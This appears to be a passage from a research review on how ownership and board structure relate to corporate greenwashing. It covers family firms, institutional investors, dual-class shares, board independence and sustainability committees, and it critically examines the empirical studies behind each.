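Outside the United States, family companies often get worse environmental ratings than other companies. Dyck and colleagues used 2022 data to examine why. Families controlled 39% of the companies they studied, and 45% were widely held, with no controlling shareholder.

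| Outcome | Family-controlled companies compared with widely held ones |
|---|---|
| Likelihood of reporting carbon emissions | No detectable difference |
| Reported carbon emissions | No detectable difference |
| Reported emissions in countries with low climate policy scores | About 20% lower |
| Score based on 73 environmental policies and targets | Lower |

Family companies seemed to be as clean as the others but had fewer policies and targets. Dyck and colleagues argue that a family with seats on the board already knows what the company emits and gains little from describing its policies to outsiders. They quote Warren Buffett, the controlling shareholder of Berkshire Hathaway, who told a shareholders' meeting in 2019 that the company keeps "needless reporting" to a minimum.

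These results also give reason for caution about peer-relative greenwashing scores. Refinitiv, which supplied the data, gives a company zero for any policy it does not report. Its environmental score had a correlation of 0.88 with the number of policies and targets, and Dyck and colleagues estimated that carbon emissions made up only 2% to 10% of the scores from Refinitiv and a rival agency. A family company that says little about its policies will therefore get a low performance rating, and its silence will make it look like a greenwasher unless its disclosure score is equally low.

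A later version of the study, *Controlled Firms Preferences and Carbon Emissions* (2025), is less favourable to controlling owners. It covers 3,769 companies from 35 countries and includes controlling owners of every type. The researchers used language models that look up documents to estimate how much each owner cared about the environment. Companies whose controlling owners cared little emitted 20% more carbon than widely held companies, while those whose owners cared a lot emitted about the same. Controlled companies compared even less well with widely held ones where cutting emissions was expensive.

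An owner's green convictions seem to keep a company from being dirtier than average, but they don't seem to make it cleaner. This weakens the earlier conclusion that family companies are at least as clean as others, although the two versions compare different groups of owners. Both versions measure performance, and neither measures the gap directly.

Family firms may also treat social matters differently from environmental ones. IESE Insight's *Social responsibility in family firms* describes research, again involving Berrone, that found family firms were less likely than other firms to adopt social practices that benefit people inside the company. A family firm's good environmental record therefore does not reliably indicate that its claims about its staff are true.

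An assessor can be somewhat more confident in a company's claims about local pollution, at least in the United States, when the company bears the name of a family that lives near its plants. The company's claims about carbon emissions still need the usual checks, because the damage from carbon is global and neighbours cannot trace it to one factory. A lack of published policies should not count against a family company that publishes its emissions. None of these studies separately examines families or founders who hold shares with extra votes.

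### Institutional investors

Large institutional investors, such as pension funds, insurers and asset managers, can question a company's managers in private, vote against its directors or sell its shares. But they may own shares in hundreds of companies and know most of them only through company reports and ESG ratings, which a greenwashing company can influence.

Yu and colleagues found lower peer-relative greenwashing scores at companies with more institutional ownership. The coefficient was −0.37, with a standard error of 0.04, and it stayed between −0.31 and −0.45 in other versions of the regression. Ownership is measured from 0 to 1, so a difference of 29 percentage points (one standard deviation) is associated with a score only 0.11 lower, or 14% of a standard deviation.

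This finding is about the gap and comes from an international sample. Like the finding on independent directors, it may be affected by overlap with the score, because institutions may prefer to invest in well-governed companies. Controlling for board independence removes only part of that overlap. Differences between countries in institutional ownership may also explain some of the result.

In *Bridging the ESG Credibility Gap*, Cepêda, Monteiro and Aibar-Guzmán (2025) distinguished long-term from short-term investors. They studied 3,465 listed companies worldwide from 2009 to 2023, about a third of them American. They measured decoupling as the difference between a company's disclosure, assessed on 18 items, and its internal policies, assessed on 20. They then compared companies where a given type of investor held more than 5% of the shares with companies where it did not.

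| Investor holding more than 5% | Difference in the gap | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Any institution | −0.050 | −0.38 |
| Long-term institution | −0.038 | −0.29 |
| Short-term institution | +0.007 | +0.05 |

The difference for long-term investors is large by the standards of this literature, but the difference for short-term investors is tiny. Cepêda and colleagues argue that long-term investors monitor managers because they will still own the shares when an exaggeration is exposed. In their view, short-term investors tolerate exaggeration as long as profits don't fall.

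The study classified pension funds, endowments and government agencies as long-term investors, and banks and other financial institutions as short-term ones, without measuring how long any of them held their shares. These labels would be wrong for a pension fund that trades often or a bank that keeps a stake for decades. Counting government agencies as long-term investors also mixes state ownership into the result. Long-term investors held more than 5% of the shares in 83% of the observations, so the comparison depends on a minority of companies that may be unusual in other ways.

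The result does not support the study's conclusion that long-term investors bring disclosure into line with policy. The average gap was −0.15, which means the typical company disclosed less than its internal policies would suggest. The negative coefficient therefore links long-term investors to less exaggeration at companies that overstate, but to more understatement at the typical company. Since the internal items are mostly policies, a company could also lower its gap by adopting a policy that it never carries out.

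Results from single countries are mixed. Cepêda and colleagues cite a study of 49 Indian companies that found slightly less greenwashing where institutions owned larger stakes, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few companies, the study could easily have missed a real effect. *The Disclosure Fog* (Zhu, Fan and Zheng, 2025) examined heavily polluting Chinese companies between 2012 and 2021. Institutional investors encouraged these companies to publish social responsibility reports but may have discouraged them from using sustainability-related phrases.

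How closely investors watch a company may explain some of these differences. Cepêda and colleagues also cite a Chinese study by Y. Li and Xiao, which found less greenwashing at companies that institutional investors visited in person. Cai and colleagues' review includes a study that found more decoupling where mutual fund investors were distracted. An investor who visits a plant can notice things that no rating covers. However, a company with something to hide may discourage visits, so the visits may not be the reason the visited companies greenwash less.

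*Talk or Walk the Talk?* (Chen, 2023) uses a theoretical model to show that investors who care about the environment can even make greenwashing worse. Suppose investors would pay an extra $10 million for a company they knew to be green, and 80% of the companies that claim to be green are telling the truth. Investors can't tell which ones are, so they pay an extra $8 million for any company that makes the claim. If investors then start to value a green company at an extra $14 million, more companies will lie. If the share of true claims falls to half, investors will pay only $7 million extra. An honest company that could go green for $7.5 million would have done so before, but now it would lose money.

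This happens only when companies can easily manipulate their disclosures, so demand for green companies should do more good where auditors or regulators check the figures. Chen's model also predicts that companies with poor business performance are particularly likely to greenwash.

Institutional investors can greenwash too. Researchers found that 21% of hedge funds that had endorsed the United Nations-backed Principles for Responsible Investment held portfolios with too little ESG exposure, according to Singapore Management University. Signing such principles is therefore weak evidence that an investor has checked the claims of the companies it owns, as is the size of its stake. Records of site visits or votes against directors over environmental matters are better evidence.

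## Founder control and dual-class shares

Large institutions can vote against a company's directors, but their votes have little effect if a founder holds shares with extra votes. A company with *dual-class shares* typically sells outside investors a class with one vote per share and keeps another class, often with ten votes per share, for its founder and other insiders. Shares of both classes usually carry an equal claim on profits.

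Suppose a company has 100 shares and its founder holds 15 of them, each with ten votes.

| | Shares | Votes | Share of profits | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 15 | 150 | 15% | 64% |
| Everyone else | 85 | 85 | 85% | 36% |

The *control wedge* is the difference between the founder's share of the votes and share of the profits, here 49 percentage points. If the founder's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, the founder can outvote everyone else with slightly more than one-eleventh of the shares. The founder in the example could sell a third of the stake and still have a majority of the votes.

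Outside shareholders cannot win a vote that this founder opposes. If two-thirds of the outside votes supported a proposal for an independent check of the company's emissions, the published result would be 24% in favour. Published results can also overstate outside shareholders' support. *Shareholder Democracy and the Challenge of Dual Class Share Structures* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) describes a company where one insider had 38% of the votes. Executive pay there officially received 79% support, but an estimated 63% of unaffiliated shareholders' votes were in favour. Across dual-class companies in the S&P 500, removing insiders' extra influence from the results lowered average support for executive pay in 2024 from 92.9% to 85.6%.

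### Entrenchment and insulation

Battocletti, Enriques and Romano, in *Dual Class Shares in the Age of Common Ownership*, describe the usual debate about dual-class shares as a trade-off between keeping visionary founders in charge and letting them take private benefits at other shareholders' expense. Each side of the debate implies something different about environmental conduct.

The entrenchment argument is that a founder whom nobody can remove will use the company's money to buy a good reputation. Suppose a founder has 64% of the votes but only 15% of the shares, and a $10 million green publicity campaign would bring in only $4 million. The founder would bear just $0.9 million of the $6 million loss, so a founder who would pay $2 million to be admired as an environmentalist would go ahead. If the same 64% of the votes came from owning 64% of ordinary shares, the founder would bear $3.8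 million of the loss and cancel the campaign. *Managerial Entrenchment and Corporate Social Performance* adds that entrenched managers may also court groups other than shareholders because those groups can help them stay in power.

The insulation argument is that the same founder can be patient. A post on the blog of ECGI, a corporate governance research institute, argues that controlling shareholders are best placed to pursue radical low-carbon innovation because they have vision, tolerate failure and face no deadline. It suggests that climate-conscious investors should give up some control rights on condition that the company meets an ambitious carbon target. The wedge between voting rights and share ownership does not distort this decision, because a founder with 15% of the shares pays 15% of the cost of a cleaner process and gets 15% of the return. An investment that is profitable for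 the company is therefore profitable for the founder too. A hired chief executive might lose the job before the returns arrived.

Neither argument supports a firm prediction about greenwashing. A founder who wants admiration may get it by making environmental claims, which cost less than cleaner factories, and this would widen the gap between claims and performance. But an entrenched founder who doesn't care what outsiders think might neither clean up nor claim to, which would leave no gap. A founder insulated from investors has less need to impress them, but also less to fear from them if a false claim is exposed.

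Founders can still lose a lot of money when that happens. *Managerial Response to Investor Environmental Demand* (Gillan, Sekerci and Starks, 2023) covers 208 Swedish companies and finds that the largest shareholder had, on average, 59% of their share portfolio in the one company. A founder with a 15% stake may therefore have a large part of their wealth in the company, even though they bear only a small part of its loss.

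### Lower scores at dual-class companies

In a company with one class of shares, insiders who own more also have more votes, so it is hard to tell whether ownership or voting power affects the company's behaviour. Dual-class shares separate the two. Knowledge at Wharton's *The Effects of Dual-Class Ownership on Ordinary Shareholders* describes research that used this separation and found that companies had better results where insiders owned large stakes and worse results where insiders had heavy voting control.

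*Is Insider Control Good for Environmental Performance* (2018) found that dual-class companies had worse environmental ratings than single-class ones. The difference came from companies where insiders' share of the votes far exceeded their share of the equity. A small increase in insiders' voting control was associated with better performance, but too much was associated with worse performance. The size of insiders' stakes made no difference on its own.

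Studies of corporate social responsibility (CSR), which includes the treatment of staff and communities, mostly link dual-class shares to worse performance. Cullinan, Mahoney and Thorne (2020), in *CSR Performance*, found lower CSR scores at dual-class companies than at single-class ones. Forst, Chavez and colleagues (2021), in *Excess insider control and corporate social responsibility*, linked a wider wedge between insiders' voting rights and their share of the equity to lower CSR performance, mainly towards employees and communities. The link was weaker at companies with plenty of money. Dual-class companies with lower CSR performance also paid their executives more, which Forst and colleagues interpret as insiders keeping company resources for themselves.

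This is evidence of entrenchment, but insiders in these studies seem to neglect social responsibility rather than use the company's money to look responsible. If founders were spending money on their image, CSR scores should rise, because policies and programmes count towards the ratings.

Dual-class companies may spend more on their image as they age. In *CSR performance of dual-class firms in different life cycle stages*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that among American public companies between 1991 and 2018, young dual-class companies did less CSR than their single-class peers, but mature ones did more. *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (2019) reports that as dual-class companies mature, the premium on shares with extra votes rises and the companies' investment responds less to good opportunities. The rising premium suggests that control becomes more valuable to its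 holders. Together, these findings are consistent with founders spending more on their reputations as their companies age, but also with patient founders whose early investments have paid off. Mature dual-class companies are also the ones that remain after others have merged their share classes or been taken over.

Results from other countries are mixed. Zouaoui reports significantly lower CSR performance at French listed companies with a control wedge. Family ownership strengthened the effect, and other large shareholders cancelled it out. Lopatta, Jaeschke and colleagues (2017), in *International Evidence on the Relationship between Insider and Bank Ownership*, also found lower CSR performance where insiders or other large shareholders owned more. But Dong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Goodwill Hunting*, found that controlling owners with more control rights promoted CSR, apparently to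 gain goodwill.

These studies all measure performance, not the gap between performance and claims. Their results may also reflect differences between founders, who choose the share structure, usually when the company first sells shares to the public. Founders who insist on keeping control may differ from others in ambition, industry or attitude to regulators, and any of these could affect CSR. Company fixed effects help little because the structure rarely changes. The French result held after checks for this bias, but such checks depend on assumptions that are hard to verify.

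### Low scores and quiet companies

In *Control Rights and Corporate Sustainability Around the World*, Dyck, Lins and colleagues (2018) studied 3,487 companies from 41 countries, excluding the United States. Family-controlled companies had environmental scores 9% to 13% lower than widely held ones. The researchers concluded that controlling families, who are free to follow their own preferences, care little about the environment. But when they later looked at carbon emissions, they found no detectable difference, so the low scores may partly reflect how little controlled companies publish.

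Ginglinger (2026), in *Are Family Firms Greener*, finds the same pattern in research on family firms. Studies based on companies' own disclosures tend to find average or poor environmental performance, while those based on emissions or green innovation find that family firms do better. If founders are equally reluctant to publish policies, a dual-class company's low CSR score may mean that it discloses little, which is the opposite of greenwashing. Nobody seems to have repeated the American dual-class comparisons with measured emissions.

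The 2018 study offers better evidence on whether outsiders can change a controlled company. Environmental scores were 8% to 10% higher where directors needed a majority of votes to be elected. The link was somewhat weaker but remained with company fixed effects. At widely held companies, more independent boards and less entrenched chief executives were also associated with higher scores, but at family-controlled companies only the majority rule made a difference. Reforms that give outsiders more power probably do little where one person has most of the votes.

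### How controlled companies respond to investors

Sweden is a good place to study founder control because about half of its listed companies have dual-class shares and a public register records every shareholder. Gillan and colleagues asked whether companies with powerful owners respond more or less when investors want greener companies. They measured this demand each year between 2009 and 2015 by how much more highly the stock market valued companies with above-average environmental scores than the rest. A simplified version of their regression is:

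environmental score = a + b × demand + c × dual-class + d × (demand × dual-class)

The environmental score runs from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.234. The estimate of c was negative and the estimate of d was 0.076, so dual-class companies' scores rose more when demand was high. Gillan and colleagues conclude that long-term owners make managers respond to investors' environmental concerns.

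The effect is smaller than they suggest. They report that a one standard deviation increase in the last term goes with a score 7 percentage points higher. But that term is zero for every single-class company and about 1.85 for every dual-class one, so its standard deviation mostly reflects the difference between the two groups. Demand only ranged from 1.64 to 2.06, and moving across that whole range changes the difference in score between dual-class and single-class companies by 0.076 × 0.43 = 0.03, or 14% of a standard deviation.

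Demand was also the same for every company in a given year, so the result depends on at most seven values of demand. The negative c describes dual-class companies in a market with no demand, which never occurred in these years, so it is not evidence that dual-class companies had lower scores in practice.

Gillan and colleagues controlled for industry and used the previous year's ownership. They also included company fixed effects when testing the general response to demand, but not in the dual-class comparison.

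A company that improves its score when investors will pay for it could be cleaning up or greenwashing, because the rating rewards both. Some questions cover whether a company describes its environmental organisation and presents its policies, while others cover changes in emissions. At AAK, a vegetable oil company, the score rose in 2014 because of its figures for waste, energy and water, while the part for policies and preparation did not change. Splitting the score this way for all 208 companies would show whether founders and families respond to investors by improving environmental performance or by producing policies and descriptions.

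### Companies that merge their share classes

Some dual-class companies convert all their shares to one vote each, which is called *unification*. This removes the wedge between votes and ownership while the company's history, industry and often founder stay the same, so it should be a better test of the wedge's effect than comparing different companies. *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* includes unifications and finds results consistent with its main ones, but these are about finance. No study seems to have tracked a company's environmental claims and conduct before and after unification.

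A study comparing greenwashing before and after companies unify their share classes would have to account for the timing of share sales. Companies often unify their shares voluntarily to improve their image before selling new shares, and companies about to raise money already have a reason to exaggerate. If greenwashing increased after unification, the share sale might be responsible.

Sunset clauses avoid much of this problem. They end the founder's extra votes on a date set years in advance, often when the company lists, so the date can't be a response to what the company is claiming when the votes end. Researchers could compare companies whose clauses took effect with similar companies whose founders kept their extra votes.

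### Insider ownership and the greenwashing score

The only direct evidence on the gap comes from Yu and colleagues, who included insider ownership as a control variable. They measured insiders' percentage of shares, not of votes.

| Regression | Coefficient (standard error) | Difference in greenwashing score if insiders own 15% instead of nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest estimate | −0.065 (0.104) | −0.010 |
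| Main regression | −0.099 (0.105) | −0.015 |
| Largest estimate | −0.229 (0.106) | −0.034 |

Yu and colleagues found that companies with more insider ownership had slightly lower greenwashing scores. The largest difference in the table is about 4% of a standard deviation. The coefficient was significant at the 5% level in four of the 24 regressions in their main tables. All four used the United Nations development index instead of national income, so the result depends on how the regression accounts for differences between countries.

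Without controls, insider ownership had a slight positive correlation (0.05) with greenwashing scores. Companies with more insider ownership tended to have less institutional ownership, which is associated with higher greenwashing scores. This may explain why the sign changed when the regression included both types of ownership.

These figures are weak evidence about founders. Insiders owned only 3% of the average company, so few companies in the sample can have had a founder with a 15% stake. A founder with 15% of the shares and 64% of the votes would also look the same in the data as one with 15% of both.

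The peer-relative score would be a poor way to study dual-class companies because its performance rating includes shareholder rights, so a company may lose marks for giving its founder extra votes.

Financial misconduct bears more directly on honesty than CSR scores do. *Excess control rights in family firms* studied 2,516 listed companies in China and found evidence that a family's extra control can deter misconduct, because a scandal would also damage the family's standing. Entrenchment predicts the opposite. However, a family that avoids accounting fraud might still take more risks with a sustainability report.

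No study appears to have measured greenwashing at dual-class companies or compared it between companies run by their founders and those run by hired chief executives. For now, an assessor should barely change the estimated probability of greenwashing when a founder has control, whether the founder is known for idealism or for ignoring critics. The gap between the founder's voting power and ownership stake matters more after someone discovers a false claim. If no other shareholder is large enough to challenge the founder and the extra votes have no end date, pressure to correct the claim will have to come from regulators, courts, customers or staff.

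## Board independence and sustainability committees

Directors are better placed than outside investors to stop a misleading green claim before it appears, because the board can dismiss the chief executive and demand internal records. The exception is a company whose founder holds most of the votes and can replace any director who objects. Independent directors should be the most willing to step in, since they don't owe their jobs to the chief executive, but the evidence is contradictory. Yu and colleagues found less greenwashing at companies with more independent boards, Ghitti and colleagues found more, and other researchers found no clear difference.

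### Results with opposite signs

In Yu and colleagues' data, boards with a share of independent directors ten percentage points higher have greenwashing scores 0.09 lower on average. That is about a ninth of a standard deviation, or roughly the difference between a company at the 50th percentile and one at the 46th.

Ghitti and colleagues studied the 500 largest American public companies by revenue between 2012 and 2017. They used Refinitiv's ESG score to measure what companies promise, because it gives credit for commitments. They measured conduct with Newsweek's Green score, which outside experts review, and with environmental penalties from Violation Tracker, a database compiled by the non-profit Good Jobs First. They combined these into six measures of greenwashing.

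| Measure | Average | Change for ten more points of independence | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinitiv score minus Newsweek score | 17.3 | +2.2 | +0.09 |
| Refinitiv score before minus after deductions for scandals | 10.4 | +0.8 | +0.05 |
| Refinitiv score above the industry median, and at least one environmental penalty | 10% | +2.2 points | +0.08 |
| The same, but with more penalties than the industry median | 8% | +2.0 points | +0.07 |
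| The same, but with larger penalties than the industry median | 8% | +1.9 points | +0.07 |
| Disagreement between three rating agencies | 0.14 | +0.002 | +0.03 |

All the differences except the last are statistically significant. Measured in standard deviations, they are a little smaller than Yu and colleagues' and in the opposite direction.

Ghitti and colleagues did not test their explanation that independent directors want to improve their reputations. Testing it would require data on the other board seats that directors held or later gained. Ghitti and colleagues also cite the argument that formally independent directors may still have reasons to side with insiders.

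The make-up of American boards suggests another explanation. The average board in the sample had 11 members, 85% of them independent, which leaves one or two insiders, usually including the chief executive. Raising independence by ten percentage points therefore often means removing the only other insider, such as the finance director. The remaining directors may then hear about the company's emissions only from the chief executive, unless they invite other managers to their meetings. If so, adding independent directors could help on a board with many insiders but do harm on one with hardly any.

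### The same kind of rating on both sides

Ghitti and colleagues wanted the Refinitiv score to represent promises, but four of their six measures use a version that Refinitiv has already lowered for scandals. They call this conservative because it makes the average gap smaller, but it also changes which companies count as greenwashers.

Suppose two companies in the same industry both score 65 before deductions, the industry median is 55, and regulators fine both for pollution. The first company's case becomes a national scandal, and Refinitiv cuts its score to 45. The second company's case gets little attention, and its score stays above the median. Only the second company counts as a greenwasher, although both made the same promises and the first may have done more harm. If independent directors prevented the worst scandals but not minor violations, they would appear to increase greenwashing.

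However, fewer scandals are unlikely to explain the result, because the scandal deductions, whose size is one of the six measures, were slightly larger at companies with more independent boards.

The governance part of the rating is a more likely explanation, because appointing independent directors may directly raise a company's ESG rating, including in Yu and colleagues' data. Yu and colleagues subtract the rating as a measure of conduct, so a higher rating lowers their greenwashing score, but Ghitti and colleagues treat a rating from the same family as a promise, so a higher one raises theirs. The same companies could produce both results even if independent directors never influenced an environmental claim.

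If governance makes up a third of the Refinitiv score, ten more points of board independence would need to add only 6.6 points to the governance part to produce the whole 2.2-point increase in the gap. Newsweek's score covers the environment, so it would not rise to match.

The pattern across the six measures fits this explanation. A better governance score raises the four measures that depend on the level of the Refinitiv score, and these have the strongest links with independence. It should have less effect on the size of the scandal deductions and on disagreement between agencies, which have the weakest links. The pattern is only suggestive, because these two are also poorer measures of greenwashing. Repeating the analysis with only the environmental part of Refinitiv's score would be a simple check.

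### Incidents and independent boards

Keresztúri and colleagues count a company as greenwashing if its environmental score rose in a year when it was responsible for serious environmental damage. Companies were slightly less likely to meet both conditions after their boards became more independent. A ten-point increase in board independence lowered the chance in any one year by 0.13 percentage points.

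The researchers compare the effect of 100 more points, a reduction of 1.3 percentage points, with the 7% of companies that greenwashed at least once. But the 7% covers 13 years, while the reduction applies to a single year. If each of the 85 companies that greenwashed did so in only one year, the yearly rate would be 0.54%, and ten more points would remove about a quarter of cases. If they did so in three years on average, ten more points would remove about 8%.

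Unlike Yu and colleagues and Ghitti and colleagues, Keresztúri and colleagues used company fixed effects. They found that board independence made no difference to how often a company's score rose in a year of damage beyond its control, as one would expect, since directors cannot prevent events such as earthquakes. Companies with more independent boards were more likely to raise their scores in years without any damage, so the main result did not arise simply because their scores rose less often.

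The result is fragile. About 71% of the company-years were missing at least one figure, and the researchers filled the gaps with a statistical model. When they used only the 4,587 company-years with complete data, the estimate had the same sign but a p-value of 0.87, meaning that chance alone would produce an estimate at least as far from zero 87% of the time. Adding year fixed effects raised the p-value from 0.042 to 0.082. This could happen if boards became more independent during the period while recorded incidents became rarer for other reasons.

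Keresztúri and colleagues also split the sample by size and location, and found the link significant only among large companies outside the United States. For American companies, results from an incident-based measure therefore do not confirm that independent directors either reduce or increase greenwashing.

Directors should have the most greenwashing to prevent in energy, utilities and materials, which contained 48 of the 85 greenwashing companies. The link between board independence and greenwashing looked stronger in these industries, but the difference just missed statistical significance. It halved when the regression also allowed the effects of investor attention and public environmental awareness to differ in these industries.

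### Null results from Southeast Asia

Monalisa, Setia-Atmaja and colleagues (2025), in *Does Greenwashing Hurt Firm Value?*, studied listed companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand between 2017 and 2022. They used a program to search company reports for 140 sustainability phrases. A relevant sentence scored 1 point if it contained only words, 2 if it included a quantity and 3 if it included an amount of money. They used the average score per sentence to measure disclosure, standardised it, and subtracted a standardised performance rating.

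They calculated four versions of the greenwashing score, using either Bloomberg or Refinitiv ratings and comparing companies either within their industry or across all industries. Board independence had no significant link with any of them. The estimates were slightly positive for the within-industry versions and slightly negative for the others.

The plausible ranges run from about −0.08 to +0.07 standard deviations for ten more points of board independence. Yu and colleagues' estimate of −0.11 lies outside these ranges, so a link as strong as theirs is unlikely in these five countries.

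Monalisa and colleagues found that greenwashing lowered a company's market value more when its board was more independent, which suggests that investors in the region expect more of independent boards. The directors therefore had good reason to prevent greenwashing, but there is no sign that they did.

Iranda and Yuyetta (2026), in *When Good Governance Isn't Enough*, also found no significant link, but their study is much less informative because only 34 of Indonesia's 860 listed non-financial companies had the necessary data. They calculated greenwashing scores by subtracting an index of environmental practices from an index of environmental communication. Ten more points of board independence was associated with a score 0.08 standard deviations lower. The plausible range runs from −0.21 to +0.05, which includes both Yu and colleagues' estimate and zero.

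Indonesian companies have one board that manages the business and a board of commissioners that supervises it. At state-owned companies, greenwashing was lower where more commissioners were independent. Iranda and Yuyetta conclude that government pressure makes independent commissioners more effective. But they used state ownership to represent that pressure, so the result could reflect any other difference between state-owned and private companies. The full sample was also just 34 companies, so a few unusual ones could have produced the result. By contrast, Ghitti and colleagues cite a study in which regulatory pressure discouraged independent directors from promoting sustainability, while pressure from social norms encouraged them.

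### A tiny effect in China

In *Do board characteristics impact greenwashing?*, Ma and Ahmad examined 587 Chinese manufacturers between 2014 and 2023. They found significantly less greenwashing, measured as disclosure minus performance, at firms with more independent boards. But their main estimate implies that a ten-point increase in independence lowers the greenwashing score by only 0.3% of a standard deviation, about one thirty-fifth of the effect in Yu and colleagues' study.

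Even that small figure may be wrong, because the tables contain impossible values. A variable that is 1 for companies with a sustainability committee and 0 for the others cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.5, but Ma and Ahmad report 0.67. They also report an average profitability of 0.41, which is higher than their reported maximum of 0.19.

| Study | Companies | Greenwashing for ten more points of independence, in standard deviations | Significant? |
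|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Large, 47 countries and territories | −0.11 | Yes |
| Keresztúri and colleagues | Large and medium-sized, 23 countries | −0.02 at most | Only in some versions |
| Ghitti and colleagues | Large, United States | +0.03 to +0.09 | On five of six measures |
| Monalisa and colleagues | Listed, five Southeast Asian countries | −0.03 to +0.01 | No |
| Iranda and Yuyetta | 34 listed, Indonesia | −0.08 | No |
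| Ma and Ahmad | Manufacturers, China | −0.003 | Yes, but with unreliable tables |

The largest estimates in each direction come from studies in which board independence may be an input to the greenwashing score. This overlap can't be the whole explanation, because the five-country study also used ratings that cover governance and found almost no association. Yu and colleagues' comparison also includes differences between countries, such as Japan's low governance scores, which could have strengthened their result.

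A reasonable estimate of the effect of independence is close to zero, leaning slightly towards less greenwashing because of the incident-based study. Keresztúri and colleagues cite Frendy and Koike's finding that independent directors were ineffective in reducing greenwashing. The difference between a board that is 60% independent and one that is 80% independent should hardly change an assessor's estimate of the probability of greenwashing.

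### Board size

Board size doesn't clearly predict greenwashing. A larger board can include more kinds of expertise and has enough members to form specialist committees, but each director may also leave the checking to the others. Yu and colleagues, Keresztúri and colleagues, and Iranda and Yuyetta all found no significant link between board size and greenwashing. Monalisa and colleagues found slightly more greenwashing at companies with larger boards, but only on one of their four measures and only at the 10% significance level.

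Ghitti and colleagues found that board size was significantly linked to two of their six measures, in opposite directions. In their table, larger boards go with a smaller gap between the Refinitiv and Newsweek scores and with larger scandal deductions, but both signs are reversed in their text. They consider the result inconclusive.

Neither directors' attendance at meetings nor the chief executive having a seat on the board predicted greenwashing in Keresztúri and colleagues' main regression. Attendance was linked to less greenwashing in one alternative version of the regression, but this is weak evidence given how many characteristics and versions they tested.

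### Sustainability committees

A sustainability committee, which some companies call a CSR committee, is a group of directors who oversee the company's environmental and social policies and often its reports on them. In theory it does this better than the full board, because it has a narrower task and can recruit members who understand the subject. But a committee is easy to set up and looks good in a report, so a company might create one purely for show.

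*Board-level governance and corporate social responsibility* (Hussain, Khan and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of 89 studies, separating CSR disclosure from CSR performance. Eleven of the 12 board characteristics compared with disclosure were linked to it at the 1% significance level, but only four of the 11 compared with performance were.

| Characteristic | Correlation with disclosure | Correlation with performance |
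|---|---|---|
| Sustainability committee | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Board size | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Independent directors | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Directors' expertise | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Number of board meetings | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Overall governance index | 0.34 | 0.02 |

The contrast between disclosure and performance is sharpest for the overall index, which covers a broad list of good governance practices. Companies that score well on it publish much more than others but perform no better. This is what we would expect if good governance mainly produced paperwork, although the two figures come from only four and six studies.

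Committees are an exception, with a slightly stronger link to performance than to disclosure. If both correlations applied to the same companies, having a committee would raise disclosure and performance ratings by similar amounts, leaving the gap between them, and so a peer-relative greenwashing score, almost unchanged. The same is true of independent directors.

These simple correlations don't control for company size. Large companies tend to have larger boards, more committees, longer reports and higher ratings, which could explain several of the correlations in the table. "Performance" is also often measured by ratings. Of the 33 studies that compared it with board independence, 17 used KLD or Asset4 scores, on which a company may do well for having the right policies. The results for committees also varied between studies much more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor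 guide to any particular country or industry.

Ma and Ahmad tested whether sustainability committees are associated with less greenwashing itself. Companies with a committee had greenwashing scores between 0.007 and 0.042 lower, depending on the version of the regression. Even the largest difference is only about 3% of the standard deviation, which was 1.29. They also report that committees make independent directors more effective, but the number in their text differs in size and sign from the one in their table.

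An effect this small, from tables with impossible values, doesn't support their conclusion that committees are not merely symbolic. According to a figure they cite, 78% of China's 100 largest companies have a CSR committee. When most large companies have one, having a committee does little to distinguish an honest company from a greenwasher.

### What makes a committee work

Studies that record only whether a committee exists treat working and symbolic committees alike. Suppose one committee in five lowers greenwashing by 0.3 standard deviations and the others have no effect. The average reduction would be only 0.06 standard deviations, which a study could easily miss. If symbolic committees also made managers feel freer to exaggerate, the average reduction could fall to zero even though some committees were very useful.

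A sustainability committee's mandate determines which claims it reviews. Many of Volkswagen's misleading claims about its diesels were in advertisements and online videos, so a committee that reviewed only the annual sustainability report would have had no reason to examine them. An effective committee needs responsibility for all of a company's environmental claims, including those made by its marketing department and brands. Companies often publish the committee's charter, which lists its duties, so outsiders can easily check which claims it covers.

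Members of a sustainability committee need to understand what they are reviewing. A director with some knowledge of chemistry could have objected to Volkswagen's coffee-filter video. General business experience is less useful for this kind of review. In Hussain and colleagues' data, directors' expertise was linked much more strongly to disclosure than to performance, perhaps because expert directors help a company write a better report without changing what it does.

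Expertise is of little use if managers control what the committee sees. Directors who receive only a finished draft can improve its wording but can't tell whether its figures are true. They need the underlying measurements and the chance to question engineers, internal auditors and outside testers without the chief executive present. At Volkswagen, the laboratory results would have looked fine, and only a comparison with emissions on the road would have revealed the problem.

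Access to both marketers and engineers may be enough for a sustainability committee to correct a claim the company exaggerated by mistake, because managers are unlikely to resist. When managers intend to mislead, the committee also needs the power to block a claim, delay a report or order a public correction. If it can only make recommendations, the chief executive can ignore them. Even a formal veto is weak if a controlling founder can replace the committee's members.

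Outsiders rarely learn about claims that a committee blocked, because the company never published them. They can look instead for corrections, such as a restated emissions figure, a withdrawn advertisement or a public admission that the company will miss a target. A correction made before a regulator or journalist intervened is the best sign that someone inside the company can reject a claim, though not necessarily the committee.

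The existence of a sustainability committee should therefore barely change an assessor's estimate of greenwashing risk. A broad charter, qualified members and direct access to data justify slightly more confidence in the company's claims, and a record of voluntary corrections justifies more. None of the studies measured these features, so the size of the adjustment is a matter of judgement.

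## Board gender diversity

Norway introduced the first national quota for women on company boards in 2003, and about 30 countries now have mandatory or voluntary quotas. Researchers have suggested four reasons more women directors might reduce greenwashing. Women may monitor managers more closely, for example by preparing better for meetings. They more often have careers outside business, which may give them stronger ties to groups such as campaigners and local communities. Their values may also differ from men's. In a 2022 survey of company directors by the accounting firm PwC, 66% of women and 45% of men said that reducing the impact of climate change was a priority even if it hurt short-term performance. Any new director, male or female, may also question the habits of a board whose members have served together for years.

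| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Less misreporting of every kind, mostly on boards where nobody else checks |
| Wider stakeholder ties | Larger effects from directors with careers outside business |
| Different values | An effect that remains after controlling for age, experience and time on the board |
| Board renewal | New male directors have the same effect, which fades as they settle in |

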